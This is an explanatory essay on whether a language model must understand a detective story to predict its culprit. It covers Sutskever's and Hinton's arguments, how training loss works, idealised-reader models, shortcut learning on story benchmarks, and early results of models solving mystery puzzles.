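# Whether a language model must understand a story to continue it correctly

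## The detective-novel argument and how a language model continues a text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates which words are likely to come next from the words so far, and by repeating this it writes letters, answers questions and finishes stories. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a program understands what it writes, and they often discuss an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective has gathered the clues and the suspects, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and starts a sentence that will end with that person's name. The task is to predict the name. A reader who gets it right has presumably followed the book, and Sutskever argues that the same is true of a machine.

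The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever's conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, in March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the recording to the day after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4. It omits the detective-novel example, which appears in a full transcript edited by Alan D. Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever used the example to explain why GPT-4 improved on its predecessor. He said that it predicted the next word more accurately, and that more accurate prediction leads to "real understanding". He saw text in general as "a projection of the world". People with hopes and motives do things and write about them, so in his view a network that predicts the writing well enough must have learned something about the people. He was blunter in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year,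 saying that predicting the next word well means that "you understand the underlying reality" from which the word came.

Sutskever had used the example before, more cautiously, in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, an October 2022 episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast. He called it "an intuitive argument" and expected a really good system to narrow the culprit down to two or three candidates. He granted that understanding is a "nebulous" concept, whereas prediction can be measured. He also mentioned that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, took in about 2,000 words when it made a prediction. That is far less than a novel, so the example was a thought experiment about a better predictor than anyone had then built.

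Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever at Toronto and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes the case without the novel. In Joshua Rothman's New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), he answered people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete by saying that to be really good at predicting the next word "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." He was just as firm in June 2026, when he told the Big Technology podcast that "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question" (reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). He was talking about a system that takes any question, and his claim depends mostly on that breadth, so a pocket calculator is not a good counterexample. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* records that he also said in this interview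 that AI models are already conscious, which is a separate and more contested claim. The abstract of his October 2026 lecture in Vienna, in TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), describes understanding a sentence as much more like folding a protein than translating the sentence into a special internal language.

### The cup story

A whole novel is too long to check clue by clue. The following mystery has the same shape and fits in a paragraph.

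> A silver cup has vanished from the study. Ada is deep in debt, and everyone says loudly that she must have taken it. Ben is the gardener. Cora is the secretary, a quiet woman whom people tend to forget. Somebody has smashed the study window, but the glass lies outside on the gravel, so nobody broke in. At the hour of the theft Ben was in the village with the constable. Everyone heard Ada at the piano for the whole of that hour, while Cora was alone. The inspector calls them together and looks from one face to the next. The thief is

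The next word should be "Cora". A blow from the garden would have sent the glass into the room, so the thief came from inside the house. Of the three people there, Ben has an alibi from the constable and Ada has one because of the piano. The debt and the gossip cast suspicion on Ada but have no bearing on who could have done it.

Version two swaps the names in one sentence, so that everyone heard Cora at the piano while Ada was alone. Everything else is unchanged, including the debt and the gossip, but the thief is now Ada. Two texts form a minimal pair when they differ in a single clue that changes the right answer. The pair is useful because a reader can easily get either version alone right for a bad reason. A reader who believes the quiet character in a mystery is always guilty will correctly answer "Cora" to version one, and a reader who just repeats the gossip will correctly answer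 "Ada" to version two.

### How a model arrives at a name

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common name may be one token, while a rare surname may take several. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. A neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable values, then uses the whole sequence to estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. This is called next-token prediction. After "The thief is", a model might give 0.55 to "Cora", 0.30 to "Ada" and 0.05 to "Ben", and divide the remaining 0.10 among words like "not" and "someone". Software picks either the likeliest token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The added tokens form the model's continuation. With random drawing, the same model can name Cora as the thief on one run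 and Ada on the next, so the probabilities are often more informative than any single ending.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the network over an enormous stock of existing text and score its prediction at every token. The score is the log loss:

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the loss is zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each adjustable value contributed to the loss, and the training program shifts each value slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Surprising tokens cause larger shifts because the upward push on the right token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability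 the model gave it. A word predicted at 0.95 produces a push of 0.05, and a word predicted at 0.01 produces a push of 0.99. Hinton makes the same point about brains in an interview transcript on The Singju Post, using the example of "fish and chips", where there is little left to learn by the time "chips" arrives.

In the cup story, three imaginary predictors can illustrate what the penalty favours. For simplicity, each divides all its probability among the three names. The figures use natural logarithms.

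| Predictor | Loss, version one (Cora) | Loss, version two (Ada) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third to each name | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always 0.90 to Cora, 0.05 to each of the others | 0.11 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.90 to whoever the clues leave | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Someone who is confident about quiet secretaries does worse over the pair than someone with no opinion, because log loss heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Across many texts, the predictor whose probabilities match how often each token follows has the lowest average loss.

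The losses over a whole text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. With logarithms to base two, that total is almost exactly the number of bits a computer would need to store the text using the model. Sutskever told Huang that training a model to predict compresses the data, and this is the mathematical sense in which it does. His intuition was that very good compression has to draw out "all the hidden secrets" in the data, since any regularity the model misses adds bits.

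In a novel of 100,000 tokens, raising the probability of the culprit's name from one in three to 0.90 lowers the loss on that token by about 0.99 and the average loss by about 0.00001. Taken alone, that is a weak incentive to follow the plot. But a model that has kept track of who was where also predicts other things better, such as which alibi the detective questions, who turns pale, and what the butler can and can't have seen. Most of the incentive to follow the plot therefore comes from small improvements in prediction throughout the book, before the last page.

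Pretraining yields a program that imitates text. As Sutskever explained to Huang, such a program in effect predicts how a random piece of text from the internet would continue, which is different from being truthful or helpful. Developers therefore add post-training, which rewards helpful or correct answers. In one common method, people judge sample answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and the model is then trained to produce answers that the second program scores highly. Learning from rewards like this is called reinforcement learning. In 2023 Sutskever described post-training as telling the network what its makers want from it, and said that it taught no new knowledge.

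In 2026, developers train language models with more than next-token prediction. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 learned only to match existing text, but that builders now also use reinforcement learning, after which a model's outputs "are no longer pure predictions". It gives the example of a chatbot that may well be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but still steers towards another punchline because its training penalised swearing. In November 2025 Sutskever said, based on what people say on Twitter, that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The finished system still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply estimate what some author would have written.

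When a model predicts the culprit's name in a detective story, pretraining rewards it for giving the name the author printed, even if the author plotted badly and the clues point to somebody else. Post-training can instead reward the name that follows from the clues.

Developers also train current models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps because of the loop described above. A model that must supply the name directly after "The thief is" has to do all the elimination inside the calculation for that one token. If it can first write that the glass lay outside, that Ben was with the constable and that Ada was at the piano, those sentences become part of the text it reads, and "Cora" is then easy to predict. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to do it silently and quite good when they could "think out loud". The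 detective-novel argument dates from that period and is about a model that reasons silently. It also applies to a model that writes out its reasoning, but what needs explaining is then how the model wrote the right reasons, since the name follows from them almost automatically.

### Three claims about success and understanding

Suppose a model names the culprit in story after story. People who cite the detective novel draw at least three different conclusions from this, often together.

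The boldest claim is that success logically requires understanding. Hinton's "that's the only way" is an example, as is the argument on the If Anyone Builds It page about a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. According to the page, a system must predict the professor's silent thoughts to predict the professor's answer, and if it gets a novel answer right the first time the answer appears, it must "necessarily" be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. A single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, and lucky guesses and memorised endings are counterexamples to the crude version. Its defenders have to restrict it to reliable success on new stories, and even then they have to show that nothing other than understanding could produce that success. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding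 "glorified autocomplete"* asked how Hinton knew that understanding was the only way, and pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse: if ChatGPT does not understand, and is very good at autocomplete, then understanding is not the only way. Which version one prefers depends on what one already believed about ChatGPT. That seems right as a criticism of the bare assertion, though the physics example at least tries to explain why nothing else would work.

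A more modest conclusion is that success is evidence of understanding. Sutskever mostly keeps to this claim, telling Greenberg that a correct guess "would suggest" that the network has understood something significant about the novel. This evidence is stronger when the rival explanations are weaker. If a system working from the clues names the right person nine times in ten, and a random guesser does so one time in three, the first gets both versions of the cup story right with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.11. A double success therefore multiplies the odds that a system is using the clues rather than guessing by about seven. It also rules out a system that always accuses the quiet suspect, because that system must fail on version two. But we cannot calculate the odds against a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Inspecting the network cannot easily settle the matter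 either, since, as Wright (2026) notes, it is hard to understand exactly what goes on inside these networks.

Gelman thinks Hinton was wrong about people more than about chatbots, because Hinton did not separate two kinds of thinking. In research meetings, Gelman writes, he often gives useful answers by loose association, when a problem reminds him of another one. At other times he has to stop, concentrate and reason the problem through. If shallow association can sound that good in an expert, fluent and helpful text is weak evidence of anything deeper. But continuing the cup story correctly takes more than fluency. Association alone leads to Ada, the name linked to the debt and the gossip, and in version one Ada is the wrong answer.

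The remaining conclusion is that training a system to succeed tends to produce understanding in it. Hinton says that by training something to predict really well "you're actually forcing it to understand". This could be true even if understanding is not strictly necessary for success, as long as it is the solution that training usually produces. A particular model might still lack understanding if its training stopped too early or led to a simpler solution.

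Sutskever and Hinton can both point to experiments. Sutskever told Huang about a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Nobody had told it which reviews were favourable, yet the researchers found a single unit inside it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Hinton likes to cite a tiny language model of his own. According to the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, it stored no sentences, learned features of words from its errors in predicting the next word, and could correctly complete sentences it had never seen. These cases show that prediction can force a network to pick up something beyond surface wording, but the mood of a product review and the features of words in a tiny vocabulary are much simpler than the plot of a detective novel.

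Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the goal of a training process does not describe what goes on inside the thing it trains. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is still doing arithmetic, not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, "it only predicts the next token" describes what pretraining rewarded and leaves open how the network makes its predictions. The phrase is therefore a bad objection to the causal claim, though the goal of training does not guarantee understanding either.

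Sutskever has since become more guarded about what training achieves. Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, quotes him as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply what they learn less well to new cases. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that larger models would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing. He doesn't withdraw the detective-novel argument in either remark, but together they suggest that a model can do very well on the kinds of text it trained on and still learn less from them than a human reader would. This counts against treating a low average loss as a direct measure of understanding.

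### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the detective novel usually stays implicit. Spelled out, it has three premises, and each has a standard objection.

1. A system that reliably predicts the culprit's name in new stories must use the clues. *Objection:* the habits of authors and of the genre may give the culprit away without them.
2. To use the clues, a system needs an account of the events: who was where, when, and what that rules out. *Objection:* a large stock of local rules, such as one that drops any name standing near the word "constable", might turn clues into names without ever assembling such an account.
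3. To have such an account, and to draw the answer from it, is to understand the story. *Objection:* one could keep the account correctly and still not grasp what a theft is or why anyone tells such stories, as the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in a language he does not know by following rules, is meant to show.

Therefore a system that reliably predicts the culprit's name in new stories understands those stories.

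The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Researchers can test whether a model uses the clues by swapping Ada and Cora at the piano and checking whether the probabilities change. Experiments can also help determine whether the model has an account of the events, but researchers first have to agree on what would count as having one. Experiments alone cannot settle the third premise, because it is a claim about what "understand" means, and two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about that.

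The wording also determines which of the three conclusions the argument supports. With "must" in the first two premises, it supports the claim that success requires understanding. Replacing "must" with "usually" weakens this to the claim that success is evidence of understanding, which may be enough for many people who find the example persuasive. The causal claim needs a further premise, that training produces a model that reliably predicts culprits. Low average loss does not establish this, because the culprit's name is one token in a hundred thousand, and a model can predict the rest of the book very well while still guessing at the name.

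## Does correct prediction require using the clues?

The argument's first premise is that a system must use the clues to reliably predict the culprit's name in new stories. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a correct prediction. In pretraining, the correct continuation is the word the author wrote. For a reader trying to solve the mystery, the correct answer is the culprit the clues support, who in a badly plotted book can differ from the one the author named. By a looser standard, an ending may count as correct if it contradicts nothing in the story and reads like an ending to this particular story.

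In most published mysteries, the author's ending fits the earlier chapters and is the one the clues point to. But Charles Dickens died in 1870 with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* unfinished, and many other writers have since supplied endings. Nobody can check a prediction against Dickens's ending, because he never wrote it. Several of the later endings may fit the chapters he did write, and whether the clues in those chapters point to one person is a separate question. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) uses the novel to distinguish a writer, who may have had one ending in mind, from a probability distribution over all the ways a text could go on. Someone who knew that distribution perfectly still could not tell which ending Dickens would have chosen.

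A language model that has only been pretrained estimates a distribution of this kind. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that a predictor which in some sense "knows" an answer will give it only if it is among the most likely completions. Suppose a careless author always convicts whomever the village suspects. A perfect predictor of that author's text would continue the cup story with "Ada", even if it had worked out from the piano and the broken glass that Cora was the thief. The name a model gives, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether it used the clues.

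### Predicting the author instead of the crime

The standard objection to the premise is that a predictor needs to know only the author's habits. In an October 2025 discussion on an online philosophy forum, *How LLM-based chatbots work*, Pierre-Normand (2025) used Sutskever's example to argue that a model must tell real clues from apparent ones and infer what the characters are thinking. Another member, posting as Metaphysician Undercover, replied that it need only predict "the habits of the author". For example, a novelist who has published thirty mysteries may never have made a servant the culprit, and may like to introduce the culprit early and then leave that person in the background. A reader who had noticed this would pick Cora, the secretary whom people forget, without considering the piano.

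Pierre-Normand replied with a case in which the chatbot also explains which clues led it to the name and connects them by reasoning that suits this particular story. He argued that only a habit of building consistent stories could account for such an answer, and he thinks that habit requires understanding. His opponent objected that the task had changed from predicting a name to saying who did it. The objection seems fair, since the detective-novel argument concerns the name alone, though the new case may support a different argument about models that give reasons. Pierre-Normand also thought that surface statistics could hardly explain even a 10–20% success rate on new stories if the chatbot gave plausible rationales. But random guessing among four suspects is right 25% of the time, so any evidence of understanding would have to come from the rationales.

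Wagner and colleagues define four idealised readers to make the dispute exact. Each reader is a rule that assigns every suspect a probability of being the culprit, given the story up to some paragraph.

- The gullible reader takes the story at face value and may settle on one prominent clue. In the cup story this reader accuses Ada because of the debt and the gossip.
- The brilliant reader makes the best possible use of the clues, meaning the undisputed facts stated in the text, and nothing else. Evidence that a detective finds off the page and keeps quiet about does not count.
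- The actual reader stands for real people, who use the clues imperfectly and also draw on what they know of the genre, which may be very little or a great deal.
- The know-it-all reader knows everything there is to know about how such stories get written. To find the probability that Cora is guilty, this reader adds up the probabilities of all the continuations in which she turns out to be.

The know-it-all has the clues too, but also has the style, the framing, the number of pages left and the author's record. How far any other reader falls short of this one is that reader's *uninformedness*:

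uninformedness of reader M = −Σ p\*(y) × log p_M(y), summed over the suspects y

Here p\*(y) and p_M(y) are the probabilities that the know-it-all and reader M give suspect y after a given paragraph. The result is M's log loss on the culprit's name, averaged over the ways the story might end. With three suspects, a reader who has no opinion scores log 3, or 1.10. Suppose that at the end of the cup story the know-it-all gives Cora 0.90, Ada 0.08 and Ben 0.02, while the gullible reader gives Ada 0.80, Cora 0.15 and Ben 0.05. The gullible reader's uninformedness is then 1.79, which is worse than having no opinion, because the story has misled this reader. The know-it-all scores 0.38, and no reader can score lower, since the sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

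Pretraining lowers a model's log loss, and the reader with the lowest expected log loss is the know-it-all. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the brilliant reader only to the extent that the two readers agree.

They agree when the story has what Wagner and colleagues call *clue sufficiency*. Each new paragraph lowers a reader's expected uninformedness by some amount, and the clues suffice if every paragraph helps the brilliant reader about as much as it helps the know-it-all:

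|brilliant reader's gain at paragraph i − know-it-all's gain at paragraph i| ≤ ε, for every i and some small ε

Both readers begin with equal probabilities for all suspects. If their gains then match at every step, the brilliant reader's expected score always equals the know-it-all's, which is the lowest possible, and the only way to reach that minimum is to give the same probabilities. Conversely, if the two readers agree throughout, their gains must match. But if the author always convicts secretaries, the know-it-all learns a great deal from the words "Cora is the secretary" and the brilliant reader learns nothing, so the ideal predictor and the ideal clue-user give different probabilities at the second line of the story.

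Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) is the running example in Wagner and colleagues. The narrator, Dr Sheppard, is the victim's physician and assists the detective, Hercule Poirot. Suspicion falls on Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needed money, had married in secret and disappeared after the murder. Sheppard is the killer, and he used a dictaphone to make it seem that Ackroyd was still alive after the murder. A chair moved out of place is a clue to where he hid the machine. The gullible reader trusts Sheppard and becomes more confident that Paton is guilty. The brilliant reader connects the chair with the alibi, notices that Sheppard's claim to have left nothing out is not a denial of guilt, and becomes more confident that Sheppard did it. Sheppard's own account contains all the facts needed, so the clues are nearly enough to identify him.

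A reader guessing by habit in 1926 would presumably have done badly with *Roger Ackroyd*, since the detective's helpful companion was not a usual culprit. Habit may also have misled some of the twenty people Wagner and colleagues tested, who read stories paragraph by paragraph and guessed the culprit as they went. On one Sherlock Holmes story, "The Man with the Twisted Lip", they did worse than a language model told to take everything at face value, possibly because they expected a twist and discounted the obvious suspect. A present-day model could also get *Roger Ackroyd* right because its training data included the ending. Changing the characters' names does not entirely rule this out, because the model may have memorized the plot too.

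The same researchers also measured how much familiarity with a writer helps in guessing the culprit. Language models wrote mysteries of 25 paragraphs each, and another model, Gemini-3-flash, guessed the culprit at successive points. In some runs, it first received up to nine earlier stories by the model that wrote the mystery. Those stories contain no evidence about the present crime, so any improvement comes from recognizing the writer's habits. For ten stories by Gemini-2.5-pro, the guesser's lead in accuracy over the gullible reader rose from 13 percentage points with no earlier stories to 43 with nine. For stories by Llama-3.1-8B, the lead did not change. These samples are small, and on the five Gemini-2.5-pro stories that people had also annotated, the lead rose only from 40 to 43 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini-1.5-pro gave the culprit the same name, Blackwood,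 in about 90% of its stories, so someone who had read two or three of them could usually have named the culprit in another without using any clues.

Wagner and colleagues suspect that the guesser gained most from its instructions, which revealed that in every story the clues would incriminate an innocent character until the end. This suggests a simple rule of choosing someone other than the person who looks guilty. The rule is based on habits, but applying it requires working out who looks guilty, which takes some reading. Habit-based prediction therefore ranges from knowing that the culprit is called Blackwood to knowing what authors do with the character everyone suspects.

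### How strongly training rewards the clues

The cup story gives a rough estimate of the incentive to use the clues. Suppose half of all such stories end like version one, with Cora as the thief, and half like version two, with Ada. A clue reader who gives the right name a probability of 0.95 in both versions has a loss of 0.05. A habit reader who always gives Cora 0.6, Ada 0.3 and Ben 0.1 has a loss of 0.51 on version one and 1.20 on version two, for an average of 0.86.

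Now suppose that authors make the secretary guilty more often, so that 95% of the stories end with Cora. The habit reader adapts and assigns a probability of 0.95 to Cora and 0.04 to Ada. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.22, which comes to 0.21.

| Share of stories ending with Cora | Clue reader's loss | Habit reader's loss | Saved by reading the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
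| 95% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The gain from using the clues is now a fifth of what it was, although the clues are just as good. In general, using the clues can remove at most the uncertainty that remains after predicting from habit. For the best possible habit reader, that uncertainty is 0.69 when the endings split evenly and 0.20 when they split 95 to 5. This gives the premise some support, because mystery writers try hard to be unpredictable, and the better they succeed, the less a habit reader can predict.

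The habit reader in the 95% case would have an excellent training loss and still give the right name in version two only 4% of the time. Contrasting stories would expose it in training. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn much as experimenters do, by meeting the same circumstances with one thing varied and registering how the continuation changes. On this account, text from a wide range of contexts teaches a model which words make a difference. Stories in which an alibi moves from one suspect to another, and the guilt moves the opposite way, would teach it that the alibi matters more than the secretary's quietness. Such contrasts are scarce when 19 stories in 20 end the same way. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) makes the compatible point that the training objective rewards all information that helps prediction, and that a model can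 pick up this information by memorising or from surface correlations.

Even the saving of 0.81 is tiny when spread over the 100,000 tokens of a novel, to which the usual reply is that the same skills also help with many other tokens. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out a version of it. They split a model's loss into two parts. One is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, because people might have written several different things. The other, the *excess entropy*, comes from the model's own shortcomings. One published formula for the average loss of a model with N adjustable values and D training tokens is

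L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.61 is the irreducible part of the loss. Multiplying both N and D by ten roughly halves the rest, so a small fall in total loss can be a large fall in the model's mistakes. The paper's example of a mistake involves a sentence about city councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that "they" means the councillors, so their loss would be zero. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that cannot resolve them incurs extra loss in many places. The same applies to a model that loses track of who was where.

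How much this helps depends on whether reading clues is one rare skill or a combination of common ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks acquire skills in discrete chunks, beginning with those that the training text uses most often. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds to this account that a network learns a skill only if enough distinct text uses it, and that rereading the same text does not help. A separate skill of identifying murderers, used once per novel, would be learned very late. But the cup story needs mostly ordinary abilities: keeping track of where people are, seeing that glass on the gravel rules out a burglar, striking names off a list. News reports, court records and repair manuals all use these. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language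 models learn component tasks before composite ones, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Arora and Goyal go further, deriving that competence at combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. Their derivation assumes that texts draw on skills in random combinations and that simple test questions capture a model's misunderstandings, so it makes the reply plausible but does not show that any actual model combines its skills when it names a thief.

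A detective novel adds a difficulty that the cup story lacks, because the decisive alibi may be two hundred pages back. According to *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), a model can predict most tokens correctly and confidently from the text just before them, even in book chapters, so standard training favours short-range cues. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suspect that giving every token equal weight in the loss keeps models from learning to use long texts well. When they instead weighted tokens by comparing the confidence of a long-context model and a short-context model, performance on long-context tasks improved.

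Ordinary training substantially rewards a model for using distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of three long-context models on six books as the available text grew. For one model, Yi, the average loss fell from 2.105 with about 2,000 tokens of preceding text to 2.015 with about 64,000. Over a thousand tokens, that reduction of 0.09 per token adds up to 90, more than a hundred times the clue reader's reduction on the culprit's name. But much of this benefit may have little to do with plot. The gains were largest for nouns and adjectives, and they correlated with how often the added text repeated the phrase that the model was completing. For example, a model that has seen "the Dowager Countess of" forty times can finish the phrase without using any clues about the murder.

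### Tests that models passed without reading the story

The habit reader above is imaginary, but researchers have built very similar systems, sometimes unintentionally. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, which gives a system four sentences of a story and asks it to choose between a right and a wrong fifth sentence. This tests correctness in the loose sense of an ending that fits. According to the paper, it was safe to say that any model doing well on the test was showing "some level of deeper story understanding".

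As a precaution, the designers had the same crowd worker write both endings to a story, and required each ending to feature one of the story's characters and to be sensible when read alone. Other workers rated the results, and nine simple methods scored at about chance. In one example, a man tries to win over a woman at work, and in the wrong ending he is happy about being rejected.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) then trained a simple classifier that used only the endings. Its inputs were sentence length, short runs of characters, and short runs of words in which a part-of-speech label replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. They trained it on 3,366 endings and tested it on 1,871 pairs. It picked the right ending in 72.4% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the best system then known scored 2.3 points higher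 than the classifier. A separate system by Cai and colleagues, which also used only the endings, reached 72.5%.

People apparently write differently when asked for an ending that makes no sense. The right endings were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47, and contained more pronouns and exclamation marks. Words like "hates" were more common in the wrong endings. The classifier could not have relied on the fact that a rejected man is unlikely to be happy, because its input did not include the rejection.

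The story still helped predict the ending. Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model and had it choose the more probable ending given the story, which was right only 55% of the time. When they divided that probability by the probability of the ending on its own, to measure how much the story had raised it, accuracy rose to 67.7%. Adding the style features raised it to 75.2%. This division removes part of the effect of habit. In the cup story, the score would measure how much the piano and the gravel raise the probability of "Cora" above what a quiet secretary would get without those clues.

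Even systems that were given the whole story did not always need it. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) describes a neural system that was more accurate when it saw only the last of the story's four sentences than when it saw all four. A later edition of the test aimed to overcome biases in how people had written the endings, according to *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT* (2019). *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that accuracy on the new edition fell from 71.5% to 64.4% for a baseline called EndingReg and from 77.6% to 60.8% for another system.

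These systems were small by present standards, so larger ones might not have the same problem. *HellaSwag* (2019) is a harder test of the same kind, with four possible endings to a short passage, such as one about a woman trying to bathe a reluctant dog. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the test kept those that models classified as plausible but people found absurd. Developers of large models have reported HellaSwag scores ever since.

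Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, gave the 10,042 questions in the benchmark's validation set to ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They asked each question with its passage, without it, and with meaningless filler text in its place. On average, the models kept 68% of their choices when the passage was deleted. Without the passage, 18% of the questions were answered correctly by all ten models, and 75% by at least one. Many wrong endings can be recognised from their wording. An automated review judged that 85% of the questions had implausible wording in the wrong options, including a sentence that recommends vinyl four times in a row. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the models also repeated many of their wrong choices and questions with close matches in the training set showed no stronger effect.

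The 68% figure does not prove that the model ignored the passage, since a choice may stay the same because the passage and the wording of the endings favour the same option. The accuracies are more informative. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion values, chose correctly about 84% of the time with the passage and 62% without it, where guessing would give 25%. The passage therefore added about 22 points, and the endings alone gave 37 points above chance. The 84% score combines both effects, and separating them requires testing the model without the passage.

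*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that write out their reasoning and, given only the answer options, sometimes work out what the missing question must have been. Succeeding without the question can therefore take some intelligence, though not the kind the test was meant to measure.

A culprit's name is less open to such shortcuts than a whole sentence, because "Ada", "Ben" and "Cora" have no grammar or style that a model could use to guess the answer. Chizhov and colleagues found a similar contrast with Winogrande, a test whose options are single words. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 got 59% of its two-way choices right with the question and 50%, which is chance, without it. In a mystery, the likely shortcuts are in the story itself, such as which character is quiet or too obviously guilty. Deleting the whole story would remove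 these shortcuts along with the clues, so a better test is to change one clue and leave the rest of the story alone.

### Which claims survive

The habit reader can name the right culprit 19 times in 20 without using the clues if authors are predictable enough, so the premise is false for that kind of success. It does hold for a stricter kind. The two versions of the cup story differ only in who was at the piano, so a system that reliably names the right thief in both must be responding to that difference. This follows from the design of the pair and needs no theory of language models. But responding correctly to one sentence is less than having an account of the events, and much less than understanding them. The result therefore supports only the first step of the argument that success logically requires understanding, namely that success requires using the clues, and only for success on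 minimal pairs.

The claim that success is evidence of understanding is more defensible, but the strength of the evidence depends on the test. When 95% of stories end with Cora, the clue reader and the habit reader each give her 0.95 in version one, so a correct answer there doesn't distinguish them. The clue reader gets both versions right with probability 0.90 and the habit reader with probability 0.04, so success on both multiplies the odds in favour of clue reading by about 24. Stronger habits in the training text make an ordinary success weaker evidence of clue reading, and make a success that goes against habit stronger evidence.

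Whether training tends to produce understanding is still an open question. Using the clues does lower a model's loss, mainly because the skills involved improve prediction throughout the text, but a model can get part of the same improvement more easily by relying on habits and repeated phrases. Average loss cannot show which of these a given model has learned, because a model that uses the clues and one that relies on habits may have nearly the same loss over a whole novel.

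## How well models solve mysteries, and on what grounds

Since 2022, researchers have given language models several collections of detective stories and counted how often the models identify the culprit. The best scores have risen from little better than guessing to well above the average reader's. A model could score well by using the clues, by habit-based prediction, or by remembering a solution from its training text. The collections differ in which of these explanations they rule out.

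### Short puzzles with a list of suspects

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), the oldest of these tests, uses 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where amateur and professional authors publish short whodunits. A typical puzzle is about 1,200 words long and stops when a character announces that they know who did it. The reader then chooses from a list, usually of four suspects. Visitors to the site had attempted each puzzle nearly 2,000 times on average. Counting only first attempts, they were right 47% of the time, and the ten best solvers managed 80 to 90%. Random guessing would give about 24%.

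Del and Fishel first tested versions of GPT-3.5, which scored between 26% and 29%. They later tested GPT-4, which scored 27% when it had to answer immediately and 38% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Random guessing on 191 puzzles will often score three points above or below 24%, so GPT-4 did no better than guessing when it answered immediately, but it did do better when it reasoned first. Sutskever used the detective novel to explain GPT-4's progress, yet GPT-4 showed no measurable ability at these puzzles when it had to name the culprit immediately, as in his example.

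In a third condition, the researchers gave each model the author's own explanation of the solution and asked only for the final answer. GPT-4 then got 83% right and the better version of GPT-3.5 got 63%. So GPT-4's main difficulty was finding the explanation, since it could usually infer the answer from one. Some of the remaining errors may come from ill-defined mysteries. Del and Fishel concede that there could be a few, since even the best human solvers miss one in every five to ten.

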